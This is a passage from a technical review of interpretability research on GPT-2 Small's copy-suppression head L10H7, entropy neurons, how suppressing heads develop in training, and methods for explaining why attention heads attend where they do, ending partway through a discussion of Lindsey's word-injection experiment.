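The OV circuit turns an attended "love" into a vector that lowers the logit of "love". If full attention would lower it by 1.8, an attention weight of 0.83 changes it by $-1.8 \times 0.83 \approx -1.5$. The logits of "love", "war" and "peace" become 1.5, 2 and 0, and their probabilities become 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, so the correct word, "war", is now the most likely.

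If the earlier layers had not favoured "love", the query would not have matched its key. All five attention scores would be 0, so each token would get a weight of 0.2 and the head would lower "love" by only 0.36. How strongly the head suppresses "love" therefore depends on the model's current guess, even when the text is the same.

L10H7 behaves similarly on real text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model tends to predict "Adobe" again, and L10H7 lowers that prediction in favour of "passwords". After a phrase about stopping "cocaine and", it lowers the prediction of a second "cocaine", and the actual next word is "alcohol".

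To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions where the head helps most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions: a token from the context was among the model's top ten guesses at the head's input, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. They found that 80% of the sampled completions met all three conditions.

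The head lowers the model's average loss only slightly. Removing its direct effect on the logits raises the loss by about 0.01, from roughly 3.03. Removing its influence through later components adds less than 0.002.

### Evidence from the weights

The behavioural test covers only the cases where the head matters most. The head's weights allow a check over the whole vocabulary, without running any text. For the OV circuit, the relevant matrix is

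$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

which has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Column $i$ lists how much the head adds to every logit when it attends only to token $i$. The term $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, the output of the first MLP for each token, stands in for the token's embedding, because later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to identify tokens mainly by it. Subtracting the original embedding from the stream after that MLP even lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

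If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is one of the ten most negative, and for 98.86% it is in the bottom 5%. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "their" and "this". An earlier "of" gives little reason to expect another, so the model may do little naive copying of such words for the head to correct.

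The suppression also reaches related words. In 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. The most suppressed token was usually a variant of it. For example, the head attends to "prisons" and lowers "prison" most, or attends to "Wrap" and lowers "wrapping" most. Similarity between the embeddings explains only part of this.

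For the QK circuit, the query input is the unembedding vector of one token, as if the model were predicting exactly that token, and the key input is $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ for another token. Each row of the resulting matrix shows which context tokens the head would attend to when the model predicts a given token. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so the head would attend most to the token that the model is predicting.

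L10H7 responds to predicted tokens in particular, but this result alone does not show that. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the same vector represents both "the model predicts love" and "the current word is love". A head that only looks for earlier copies of the current word could therefore produce the same diagonal. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the analysis with $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ on both sides, which represents a current token instead of a predicted one. The diagonal entries then ranked much worse. The pattern was reversed for L3H0, a head that does look for duplicates of the current token.

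### Whether the prediction drives the attention

The weights show what the head would do with idealised inputs. Two experiments on indirect-object prompts show that the model's current prediction also affects the negative heads when the model runs. In the first, McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers with its value from prompts containing three unrelated names. Both main negative heads then attended almost equally to the indirect object and to the first mention of the subject. The difference in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

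In the second experiment, they took the output of name mover 9.9, kept only its component along the unembedding direction of the correct name, and added increasing amounts of that component to the input of the negative heads' queries. The more they added, the higher the heads' attention scores for the name became. Because the text stayed fixed and only the component favouring the name changed, this result meets the functional test for self-referential computation and answers the question that path patching left open. It also means that the negative heads suppress less when the name movers fail. This effect accounts for 39% of the model's self-repair in this task, where self-repair means that later components compensate for the loss of earlier ones.

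A head can suppress copied tokens without reading any prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which one head copies tokens and another suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel and attend to the same tokens, so the suppressing head cannot use the copying head's output. Its outward behaviour still resembles that of L10H7, so calling a head "copy-suppressing" because of what it writes does not establish what it reads.

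### How much of the head this explains

To measure how complete their account is, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that deletes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. It splits the head's output at each position into one vector per attended token and then makes two cuts:

1. On the QK side, it keeps the vectors only from the 5% of context tokens that the logit lens ranks as most strongly predicted at the current position. It replaces the others with their averages.
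2. On the OV side, it projects each vector onto the unembedding direction of its own source token and keeps the result only if it lowers that token.

In the example, the lowering of "love" by the vector from "love" survives, and almost everything else goes.

They then compare the model's output distribution with and without the ablation. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

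$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_v \pi(v) \ln \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi'(v)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the normal distribution and $\pi'$ the one after the ablation. Let $\bar{D}_{CS}$ be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $\bar{D}_{MA}$ the average when mean ablation removes the head's entire direct effect. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{CS}}{\bar{D}_{MA}} = 76.9\%$$

The QK cut alone leaves 95.2% and the OV cut alone 81.1%, so most of the shortfall comes from what the head writes rather than where it attends. Part of it may come from the head suppressing related words, since the OV cut keeps only the attended token's own direction. The share explained rises to 88.1% in the 1% of completions where removing the head changes the output most.

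A score of 76.9% can come from explaining well under three quarters of what the head writes, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes to the logits. In the example, removing the head's push on "love" entirely gives a divergence of 0.27. Keeping half of the push gives 0.067, so the formula counts 75% of the effect as explained.

Other measures give different figures. McDougall and colleagues report 82% for the net change in loss, which lets improvements and harms cancel out, and 45% for the absolute change, which doesn't. They point out that KL divergence barely changes when an already improbable token's probability shifts, even though the loss can change a lot if that token is correct. These figures are better compared with other heads' scores than with zero, because the same two cuts leave more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers,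 although L10H7 scores highest.

The figure also relies on the head's actual attention weights, because the QK cut selects which tokens may contribute but doesn't predict how strongly the head attends to them. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction, the share explained fell to 25%, even with the OV side left intact. They raised it to 61% by including the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each vocabulary token. Many of the remaining failures involve capitalised words, which the real head attends to far more than this simplified version does.

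The query must therefore contain something besides the predicted token's unembedding. In the indirect-object task, the same name movers write both the push towards the name and this other component, which matters slightly more for L10H7's attention than the push does. McDougall and colleagues do not know what the component represents. The head may partly detect that an earlier head has copied something, as well as which token the model currently ranks highest. They also do not explain when the head acts or how strongly, so their account describes its typical behaviour much better than it predicts the size of its effect on a new text.

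### Effects on calibration

A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Training penalises confident errors heavily. When a model raises its leading guess from 98% to 99%, the loss falls by only 0.01 if the guess is right, but rises by 0.69 if the guess is wrong and the right token's probability halves. Lowering the probability of a confident guess can therefore reduce the average loss even if the guess is usually right.

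Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small reduce the entropy of the output distribution by concentrating probability on a few tokens. L10H7 raises it, and so do L11H10 and the weaker negative head L8H10. To measure overconfidence, McDougall and colleagues compared the model's curve of accuracy against stated probability with the curve of a perfectly overconfident model. On this measure, L10H7 reduces overconfidence more than any other head. (They add that removing the head turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. That contradicts the direction of their measurement and is probably a slip.)

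L10H7 lowers the loss on average, but it raises the loss on almost as many completions as it lowers it. This is not very unusual, since most heads in the last three layers raise it on more than a quarter of completions. The calibration result also doesn't show that the head's function is calibration, because a head that corrects indiscriminate copying will reduce the model's overconfidence as a by-product.

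### Entropy neurons

Some components lower the model's confidence without attending to anything. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a handful of neurons (hidden units of an MLP) in the last layer that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. These neurons have large output weights but barely raise or lower any particular token's score. Training penalises large weights, so they presumably do something useful.

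The effect of entropy neurons depends on the normalisation step just before the unembedding, which divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its size. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the vector's 768 dimensions to almost zero. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely to these dimensions. This has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks the vector's other components and all the logits move closer together. The result resembles sampling at a higher temperature.

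If an entropy neuron doubled the length of the vector in the "love and war" example, it would halve the logits from 3, 2 and 0 to 1.5, 1 and 0. The table compares this with the effect of the suppressing head.

| Completion | Before | After the suppressing head | After an entropy neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| war | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| peace | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.03 | 1.28 | 1.37 |

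The head and the neuron both make the distribution less concentrated. The head lowers the probability of one specific token, which can change the top prediction, while the neuron reduces the model's confidence without changing the order of the tokens. This kind of neuron does not need information about which token the model is predicting.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by ablating neurons twice, once normally and once with the normalisation factor frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects on the loss barely differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing the factor removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Direct logit attribution usually treats the normalisation as fixed, so it would miss these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

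The strongest one in GPT-2 Small, neuron 11.2378, is especially active on repeated text. The researchers presented 100-token passages twice in a row. During the second copy, the model becomes very confident because induction heads can continue the pattern. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first copy reduced the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting that confidence. On ordinary text, it slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

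Attention heads still influence the neuron indirectly. Inactive heads tend to attend to the first token of the text, so Stolfo and colleagues switched off induction heads by forcing them to attend there. Switching off head 5.1 lowered the neuron's activation considerably, and also switching off heads 5.5 and 6.9 brought it close to its level on non-repeating text. The group regards this as preliminary evidence that the neuron responds to a signal from induction heads meaning roughly "induction has occurred". If so, the neuron uses information about the model's own processing, though much coarser information than L10H7 reads. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on this link by investigating whether entropy neurons regulate copying when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training.

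The same group also describes token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from how often each word appears in the training data. Without any information about the context, the best prediction would be those frequencies, so moving towards them is another way to hedge. This adjustment also applies to the whole vocabulary rather than to one guess.

### How suppressing heads develop in training

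It is unclear why a model would develop a head that counteracts other heads. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories. The head may form to reduce overconfidence, or to correct naive copying by earlier heads, since most words become more likely once they have appeared, but rarely as the very next word. Or it may be a side effect of using one matrix for embedding and unembedding, which pushes a model to predict the current token again. The third theory can't fully explain these heads, because weaker negative heads also appear in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices. To test the second, they suggested checking copies of a model saved during training to see whether suppression appears together with copying.

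*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides a partial test on the indirect-object task, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, these models temporarily perform worse than chance. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the smallest model prefers the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts, even though it keeps getting better at predicting text in general. Certain heads already copy the repeated name, and nothing yet counteracts them.

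The researchers identified the head that most lowers the fully trained model's prediction of the repeated name, then traced that head back through training. In the smallest model, it is head 8.9.

| Training step | Attention to the repeated name's second mention | Direct effect on that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

They also transplanted the head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, it rose 68% and 41% of the way. The transplanted head read the early model's own activations, so at least part of the signal it needs was evidently present before the head had learned to use it.

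Copying develops before suppression during training, as the naive-copying theory predicts. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also cause this order, and they did not intervene on the copying during training to find out. They also did not test whether the suppressing heads read the model's current prediction. L10H7 attends to the indirect object, which is the model's leading guess and the right answer, and lowers it. Head 8.9 gives some reason to doubt that suppressing heads read the prediction, because it attends to the repeated name and lowers that wrong answer even in the trained model, which clearly favours the right one. It might respond to support for the repeated name that earlier layers still provide, or just to the repetition in the text.

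### Larger models

L10H7 belongs to a model with 124 million parameters, and there is much less evidence from larger models. In the published version of their study, McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families by how much each lowers the right name in the indirect-object task and the right continuation of a repeated random sequence. Among heads that did both, the two scores correlated strongly, and L10H7 ranked high on each. This suggests that negative name movers and anti-induction heads are often the same heads, running one general mechanism that earlier researchers had found in two narrow settings. Such heads appeared in models with up to about 6 billion parameters.

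McDougall and colleagues also found heads in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 that lower the score of a predicted token already present in the context, such as L26H28 in the smaller model. These heads have much weaker direct effects than those in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect-object task, the Llama heads do not divide into a positive and a negative group as the GPT-2 Small heads do. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them, but do not claim to understand the mechanism in the Llama models.

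As of October 2026, there seems to be no published analysis of a copy-suppressing head in a larger or more recent model that is nearly as detailed as the one of L10H7. Related studies mostly describe the effect of suppression on the output rather than what triggers it. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses the weights of Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL to compute how strongly each head suppresses particular tokens, and finds that these scores correlate with the heads' actual outputs. The scores do not show whether a prediction triggers the suppression. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that models handle negated statements partly by suppressing the original concept, but the trigger there could be the word "not" in the text.

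When a model lists several correct answers to one question, it has to avoid repeating those it has already given. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined which heads raise the logits of answers during this task and which lower them. Most heads did a moderate amount of both, and heads that promoted answers more often also tended to suppress them more often. If that holds generally, searching a larger model for one dedicated head like L10H7 may fail even if the model does suppress answers.

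## Explaining why a head attends where it does

McDougall and colleagues already suspected that L10H7 responds to predicted tokens, so they knew which directions in its query to test. For a less familiar head, patching may show that its attention matters but not what in the query matches what in the key. Several methods split the attention score into smaller contributions to look for this match.

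### The score as a sum over pairs of features

Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

$$\text{score}_{ts} = x_t^T \, W_Q^T W_K \, x_s$$

This is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in $x_t$ when $x_s$ stays fixed and linear in $x_s$ when $x_t$ stays fixed. If both vectors are sums of parts, the score is therefore a sum over all pairs of parts, with one part from each position. Researchers often describe the residual stream as a sum of features, which are directions that represent properties such as "this word is a first name". Each feature has a strength at each position. With query-side features $f_i$ of strength $a_i$ and key-side features $g_j$ of strength $b_j$, the score becomes

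$$\text{score}_{ts} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, b_j \, \left(f_i^T W_Q^T W_K \, g_j\right)$$

The term in brackets is the interaction between the two features. It depends on their directions and the head's weights, but not on the text.

To use "All's fair in love and" again with invented numbers, suppose the stream at "and" contains a feature for "the next word is love", with strength 2.0, and one for "the current word is a conjunction", with strength 1.0. The stream at "love" contains a feature for the word itself, with strength 1.5. If the prediction feature has an interaction of 0.8 with the word feature, it contributes 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score. If the conjunction feature has an interaction of 0.1 with the word feature, it contributes 1.0 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The total is 2.55, nearly all of it from the match between the predicted word and the word in the text.

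A large contribution to a position's score doesn't guarantee that position much attention, because the softmax weighs each score against the others. If the only competing position scores 0.15, "love" gets 92% of the attention. If the prediction feature also adds 2.4 to the competitor's score, the two positions get 50% each, so the feature no longer makes the head favor "love".

### What frozen attention patterns hide

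Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model arrives at its output for one prompt. The nodes are features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. Researchers obtain the features by replacing the MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time.

Attention makes the graph's edges hard to define because a feature can change both what a head copies and where it attends, so its effect depends on everything else in the residual stream. To avoid this, researchers freeze the recorded attention patterns, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, which makes each head's output a linear function of the value vectors. Doubling a source feature then doubles its effect, and researchers can add up the effects that travel through different heads.

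An attribution graph that freezes attention patterns can't explain why a head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". With attention frozen, the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found it.

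A graph that holds attention weights constant loses more of the explanation when a head reads a prediction through its query. For L10H7, such a graph would connect "love" in the text to a lower logit for "love". It would not connect the prediction at "and" to that drop, because the prediction affects the logit only by changing the attention weights.

Multitoken transcoders, an earlier Anthropic method, extend transcoders to attention layers but have the same gap. They detect features at one position, move them to later positions, and write the result there. To move a feature, they use a fixed mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's real heads, with one learned weight per head. They are trained to reproduce the layer's output with few active features. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model.

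One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. This could come from comparing each token with the model's prediction, or just from keys that mark rare tokens. Multitoken transcoders can't show which explanation is right because they reuse the original model's attention patterns.

The transcoders are more useful for showing which heads carry a feature. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads, although the team describes its results as preliminary.

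### Query-key attributions

Kamath and colleagues recover the missing information with query-key attributions, which expand a real head's attention score into terms for pairs of features. The features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild an activation from a few active features in a large dictionary. These features don't capture the whole activation, so each position also has a constant bias and an error term. The expansion includes every combination of features, bias and error, and its terms sum exactly to the score. Researchers sort the terms by size and inspect the largest.

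To decide which heads to inspect, researchers compute each head's loading on an edge, which is its share of the effect that the edge represents. The loading is the product of the two features' strengths, the attention weight, and a measure of how far the OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Computing loadings is impractical when the features are many layers apart, because the number of possible routes between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, three layers allow 1,728 chains of one head per layer. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an SAE at every layer, so that each edge passes through only one attention layer.

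For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the team chose roughly 3–10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from their keys at "Sally", leaving the rest of the computation there unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. When the team froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that heads in later layers otherwise compensate.

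Other interventions changed the query side. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", the model normally outputs "grand", but weakening the "opposite" features in the query made it output synonyms of "small" instead. This is good evidence that those features help direct the attention, although they represent a word in the prompt rather than a prediction.

A multiple-choice example is closer to self-reference. When asked when the Second World War ended, the model chooses "1945" because certain heads attend to a "correct answer" feature at that option. Part of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads favour correct answers regardless of what the query position contains. Moving the "correct answer" feature to other options changed the model's choice.

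The prompt does not mark any option as correct, so these heads respond to a judgement the model computed itself. But they use this judgement as information about the options, not about the model, so the case is borderline under the functional definition of self-reference. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model forms the judgement, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions. The study also describes concordance heads, whose attention depends on whether a stated answer fits the question.

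The interventions support the individual explanations, but the study uses selected examples and does not measure how often the method succeeds. Researchers also have to find the important competition between positions by hand. The basic expansion leaves out rotary position encoding, which many recent models use. This encoding rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the interaction between two features varies with the distance between their tokens.

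### Signals in the head's own weights

Attention-causal communication (ACC) needs no trained dictionary, because it takes its directions from the head's weights. A singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix of the QK circuit as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_Q^T W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^T, \qquad \text{score}_{ts} = \sum_k (x_t \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each query-side direction $u_k$ interacts only with its partner $v_k$ on the key side, with strength $\sigma_k$. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 such pairs, far fewer than the possible pairings of features from a large dictionary.

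Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that only a few pairs usually matter on the indirect-object task, often two or three. They set aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less and treat the rest as the signal. For example, if the terms are 3.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.6, the last three sum to −0.1, which leaves 3.0 and 1.0.

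In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella turn this into a causal question. When a head attends to a token, ACC looks for a small set of earlier components and a small subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended there. The softmax makes this hard to compute, so ACC uses a linear substitute called relative attention. Franco and Crovella's poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines it as the token's score minus the average score of the other visible tokens:

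$$r_{ts} = \text{score}_{ts} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne s} \text{score}_{tj}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. ACC selects the fewest singular directions that account for the relative attention, then the fewest components that write enough along those directions.

The linear substitute can give credit to components that hardly affect the head's attention. Suppose a head can see five tokens, with scores of 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and an earlier component raised each of the first two scores from 3 to 4. Relative attention credits the component with 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for the first token. But the attention on that token rose only from 0.47 to 0.49, because the second token's score rose by the same amount.

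Its successor, ACC++, measures effects on the actual attention weight. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe the procedure for the query side as follows:

1. Choose a head and two tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs.
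3. Project each output onto each query-side singular direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients, then remove the candidates in order of effect until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates are the explanation for where the head attends. On the key side, the procedure removes a candidate from all visible tokens at once because the tokens compete for attention. ACC++ starts with components that affect the output directly and repeats these steps for each head it encounters, tracing a circuit backwards through the model. The threshold is a constant divided by the number of visible tokens. Franco and colleagues use a constant of 2.5 for the indirect-object task, which would give a threshold of 0.17 for 15 tokens. They chose the constant by a heuristic,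 and a lower one produces larger circuits.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit had 205 nodes and 639 edges with ACC, and 85 nodes and 154 edges with ACC++. In Gemma-2 2B, it shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. Smaller circuits are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Better evidence is that removing the selected signals affected the models' performance on the task much more than removing random signals did. ACC++ circuits also overlap with previously published circuits about as well as ACC circuits do.

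A language model then described each signal based on texts in which it is strong, and an automated judge tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. Descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Most signals in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, therefore have no verified description, even though the method identifies them as causes of attention.

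The same head can also rely on different signals in different prompts. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and this mark causes name mover 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes before the subject, 9.9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. An explanation of a head's attention in one prompt therefore may not apply to another.

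### Comparing matched and mismatched pairs

Contrastive covariance starts from a feature that the researcher names in advance. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries with two sets of keys. In one set the feature matches the query, in the other it doesn't, and everything else should stay the same on average. They then compute

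$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. For a simple case, suppose queries and keys have two components, the feature is the sign of the first, and its value is always +1 or −1. The average product of the first components is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for mismatched pairs, so the difference is 2. The second component has the same distribution in both sets, so its products cancel:

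$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the query and key directions that carry the feature. The number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the feature occupies.

Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on an artificial task whose features they knew. The method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all the features. When it didn't, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the estimate failed.

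They then applied the method to the open models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. When a prompt lists items from several categories and asks for one category, certain heads attend to the items in that category. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping the keys' coordinates in this five-dimensional space moved much more attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it than swaps in random five-dimensional spaces did. Some attention stayed where it was, so these dimensions don't contain everything the heads match.

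Another task described which object was in which box and asked about one of them. The heads matched both the object's identity, which took 9 or 10 dimensions, and its place in the order, which took 2 or 3. Swapping both moved most of the attention to a different box. Lee and colleagues also split the scores into contributions from identity, order and an unexplained remainder, which shows how much the method misses. The method can find only features that someone has thought to define, and a poorly matched comparison could attribute attention to the wrong feature.

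The methods differ in what they require and what they produce:

| Method | Required input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitoken transcoders | Activations from many texts | Features and the heads that carry them | Training the transcoders |
| Query-key attributions | One prompt and a feature dictionary for each layer | Feature pairs ranked by their contribution | Training the dictionaries and inspecting the pairs |
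| ACC | One prompt | A subspace and the components that write to it | One forward pass and a decomposition of each head's weights |
| ACC++ | One prompt and an attention threshold | A circuit of component-direction signals | The same, plus gradient estimates for the candidates |
| Contrastive covariance | A named feature and many matched and mismatched pairs | The query and key directions for that feature | Designing the comparison and running the prompts |

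### Distinguishing a prediction from a feature of the text

A feature at "and" that matches the key at "love" could mean "the next word is love" or only "love appeared recently". The two usually occur together, since the earlier "love" leads the model to predict "love" next, so a description based on texts where the feature is active might fit either meaning. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the prediction while keeping the text fixed, as McDougall and colleagues did with L10H7.

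To show that a head reads the model's own prediction, query-key attributions would have to give the largest contributions to a query-side feature that represents the expected next token. Researchers would then need to strengthen or weaken that feature only in the head's query and measure how its attention changes. Weakening the earlier computation that produces the prediction should have the same effect as weakening the feature. The "Aunt Sally" experiment doesn't meet this standard because it changed only the keys. The query for an aunt's name could come from a partial prediction of the next word or just from the word "Aunt" at the query position.

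ACC++ could show that L10H7's query receives a signal from name mover 9.9, but name movers also write information other than the push towards a name, and L10H7 responds to that too. For L10H7 to be reading the prediction, the signal would have to follow the unembedding direction of whichever token the model predicts, across many different tokens, and changing only the component along that direction would have to move the attention. A single singular direction is unlikely to be enough, since it carries only one number for the whole vocabulary. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so it can't show whether the MLP was contributing to a prediction or responding to a word in the text.

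For contrastive covariance, researchers could count a key as matching when its token is also the model's current best guess. On the indirect-object task, the best guess is nearly always the name that occurs only once, so the comparison could isolate that property instead. The examples would have to include cases where the best guess is not that name, such as prompts on which the model guesses wrong. Lee and colleagues swapped keys, but a prediction forming at the current position enters through the query, so researchers would have to make the swap in the query. If the head reads a prediction stored at an earlier position, they would need to change the key at that position and leave the token as it is.

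## Heads that compare written text with the expected answer

To judge whether a statement is right, a model needs something to compare it with. It might use an association in its weights, such as the link between bananas and yellow, or another number in the same text. It might also use its own earlier prediction, part of which persists in the cached keys and values. Only the last comparison is self-referential, but all three can lead the model to give the same answer, such as "yes" or "that was a mistake".

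### Concordance and discordance heads

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". The team found no clear evidence that the model uses the obvious strategy of working out the colour of a banana and then comparing it with the colour in the question.

They traced the "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the position of "banana", where general noun features and some banana features are active. These inputs vary a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. The important difference is that one group of heads, the concordance heads, carries the input in the yellow prompt, while another group, the discordance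 heads, carries it in the red prompt.

Both kinds of head form their query at the colour word and match it with the key at "banana". The team split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features and found that the yellow-banana pair raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while the red-banana pair does the reverse. The OV circuit of a concordance head then turns features at "banana" into the "plausible property" feature, while that of a discordance head turns them into the "discordant statement" feature.

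In an example with invented numbers, a concordance head can attend either to "banana" or to the first token of the prompt, where inactive heads tend to attend. The first token scores 1, and "banana" scores 3 if the colour word is "yellow" and −1 if it is "red". The head then gives "banana" 88% of its attention in the yellow prompt and 12% in the red one, so it writes "plausible property" about seven times as strongly for yellow. The content at "banana" is nearly the same in both cases, so the model's verdict depends on how much the head attends to it.

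To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to these heads, leaving their other inputs to the yellow prompt unchanged. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended to it more. Even moderate changes flipped the answer to "No". Since the prompt still contained the word "yellow", this is good evidence that the match inside these heads controls the answer.

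Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. To explain this difference, Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that every aspect has to fit before the model answers "Yes", while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No". A person, for example, can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. The experiments don't show what each head checks.

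The same heads also respond to arithmetic. Given "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attend from "23" to the "5", and attend less if the "5" is replaced with a "6". The query contains a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which matches the "5". The model therefore seems to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart, and again the team saw no clear sign that it first computes the sum and then compares it with 23.

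The two kinds of head differ similarly in their weights, with the eigenvalues of the matrix $W_Q^T W_K$ skewing positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. Roughly speaking, positive eigenvalues produce high scores when the query and key point in similar directions, and negative ones do so when they point in opposite directions. This suggests that these heads respond to matches or mismatches fairly generally, although the team does not know how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

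The user wrote the whole statement, and the expectation that bananas are yellow comes from the model's features and weights, so the mechanism doesn't require access to an earlier prediction. The same mechanism would be self-referential if the key contained the model's own prediction of a word and the query contained the word that actually appeared.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

Lindsey suggests that a match of this kind might explain his prefill experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the out-of-place word "bread" as intended only if he had injected a vector for it beforehand. In the full test, he shows the model a sentence and asks it to say the word that comes to mind, adding the vector while the model processes the sentence. He then supplies a random word as the model's reply and asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident.

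To get the vector for "bread", he takes the activations just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The model is about to talk about bread at that point, so adding the vector may imitate an intention to say "bread".

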